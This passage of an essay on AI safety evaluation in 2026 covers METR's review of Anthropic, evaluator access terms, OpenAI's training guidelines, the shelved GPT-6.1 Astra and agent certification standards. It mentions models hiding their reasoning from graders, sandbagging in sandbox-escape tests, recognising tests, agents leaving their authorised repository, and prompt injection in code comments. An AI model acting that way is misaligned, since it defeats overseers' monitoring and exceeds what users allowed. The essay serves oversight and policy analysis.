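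Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the risks that worry METR. This is a serious reason to withhold a research method from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from every other qualified reviewer. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report.

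The same assessment shows how much can depend on where a threshold lies. Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubled its rate of progress. In August it said publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". 80,000 Hours reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 using Anthropic's private numbers. METR's own estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the scores could not show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it had crossed the threshold.

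### Access and independence

Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators changed in October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their findings, and they may challenge the redactions in public.
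- At the highest level, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with similar rights to publish.

McCandlish says the acceleration study was separate from this programme, so its redactions do not show how the new terms work in practice. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. But model architecture remains off limits even at the highest level, which could matter a great deal because METR's confidence in monitoring written reasoning rested partly on information about architecture.

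An evaluator's independence also depends on who chooses and pays it. METR relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies, though it still depends on them for access. Experts told Reuters they worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. The companies can also limit what reviewers look for. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions before the Hugging Face investigation began.

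### OpenAI's safety cases and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' measures for alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding cheating, block a model from advancing if it recognises tests too often, and keep transcripts where nobody can alter them. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because training could otherwise teach the model to hide what it is doing. A monitor should be able to pause a training run before harm occurs.

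OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted whether they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines therefore did not require a finished safety case. They also covered only training, so they did not apply to an agent's conduct in a customer's repository.

By November OpenAI had gone further, introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During training, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on containment and monitoring, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the sandbox, which tests the first claim in the repository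 example. But this test depends on the attacking models doing their best, because a model that deliberately held back would make the sandbox look stronger than it is.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests can stop a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company abandoned a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

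OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra does not show that the tests are good enough to justify releasing a model. A few convincing failures justify waiting, but a release requires evidence that failures are rare in untested situations. The earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed within its scope better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, but did worse in UK AISI's supply-chain simulation, whose results came out after the release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also followed months of incidents and a pause in training, which may have made OpenAI more cautious about a result it would once have accepted.

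### What an auditor could certify

In 2024, lawmakers and executives were already planning to rely on safety tests. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and other researchers worried that the necessary tests did not yet exist. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* that auditors were still working without standard criteria. The paper is a draft for MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks.

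The ladder rates an agent separately for each kind of task, because an agent that handles airline bookings well may be unreliable at stock control. Above a research grade, an agent must show in turn that it is:

1. capable of the task
2. bounded, so that it does not act outside its intended task
3. confidential, controlled by its user and robust in unusual circumstances
4. secure against attackers
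5. reliable, which includes being predictable and explaining its actions.

Testers do not assess the higher levels until an agent has passed the lower ones. This saves effort, but an agent could earn the "bounded" label before anyone had tested whether it stays in its repository in unusual circumstances or under attack. The Irregular and Hugging Face incidents happened when agents could not complete their tasks as intended, and a prompt injection in a code comment could also send an agent outside its repository. A company would be wrong to assume that the label covers these situations.

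National bodies have given more advice on how to run tests than on what result is good enough. UK AISI's lessons from its July incident and the practices three US agencies recommended in October both concern containment and monitoring. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No protocol for testing an agent's conduct has that status yet, so an auditor could check that a provider had used a recognised method without learning whether the agent stays within its limits.

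An auditor can still certify a narrower claim. For the coding agent, she might sign a statement that a named model, with a named scaffold and listed permissions, changed nothing outside the repository in 3,000 runs on tasks drawn at random from the company's recent work. She would base it on file comparisons and network logs instead of the agent's own reports. She could also confirm that the company had disclosed every earlier round of testing and that the live system had the same permissions as the tested one. She could not certify that the agent will change nothing outside the repository next year.

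A reviewer can also reject a poor argument without having a better test. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. This kind of review works only if the reviewer sees enough of the evidence. For an earlier review, METR (2025) saw the material Anthropic had redacted from a report on sabotage risk, so it could judge that the redactions were justified on balance.

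### Whether to set standards now

The case for waiting is that a standard can keep a weak method in use. OpenAI could withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, but a law that named the benchmark would have taken longer to correct. Karnofsky accepts in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that premature rules, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress.

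An OpenAI proposal of 30 November 2026 runs a similar risk. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they build models beyond agreed limits. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests setting common benchmarks with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to compare between companies, but two models could have the same perplexity and differ greatly in how much of their reasoning a monitor can read.

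Karnofsky also argues against waiting for mature risk management, since it could take decades and tolerating high risks until then could be worse than starting with imperfect rules. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early, try them out and revise them often. Critics should then ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. OpenAI adds that its September pause was costly and that common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals.

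The terms of METR's access improved as companies and evaluators gained experience. This partly supports Karnofsky's view, because it is evidence that practice improves methods. But the arrangements were voluntary, so they are not evidence that legal requirements would do the same.

Both arguments are easier to satisfy if a standard specifies what developers must report instead of naming a test and a pass mark. A rule requiring developers to disclose the scaffold, the permissions, the number of runs, every earlier round of testing and the grader's error rate would remain useful when the benchmarks changed. It would also give researchers the data they need to improve the tests. Such a rule would not stop a release by itself. OpenAI's proposal for international standards includes "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks,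 urges to set global rules*. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release. Unless a government added such a requirement, the developer would still decide whether its own evidence was good enough.
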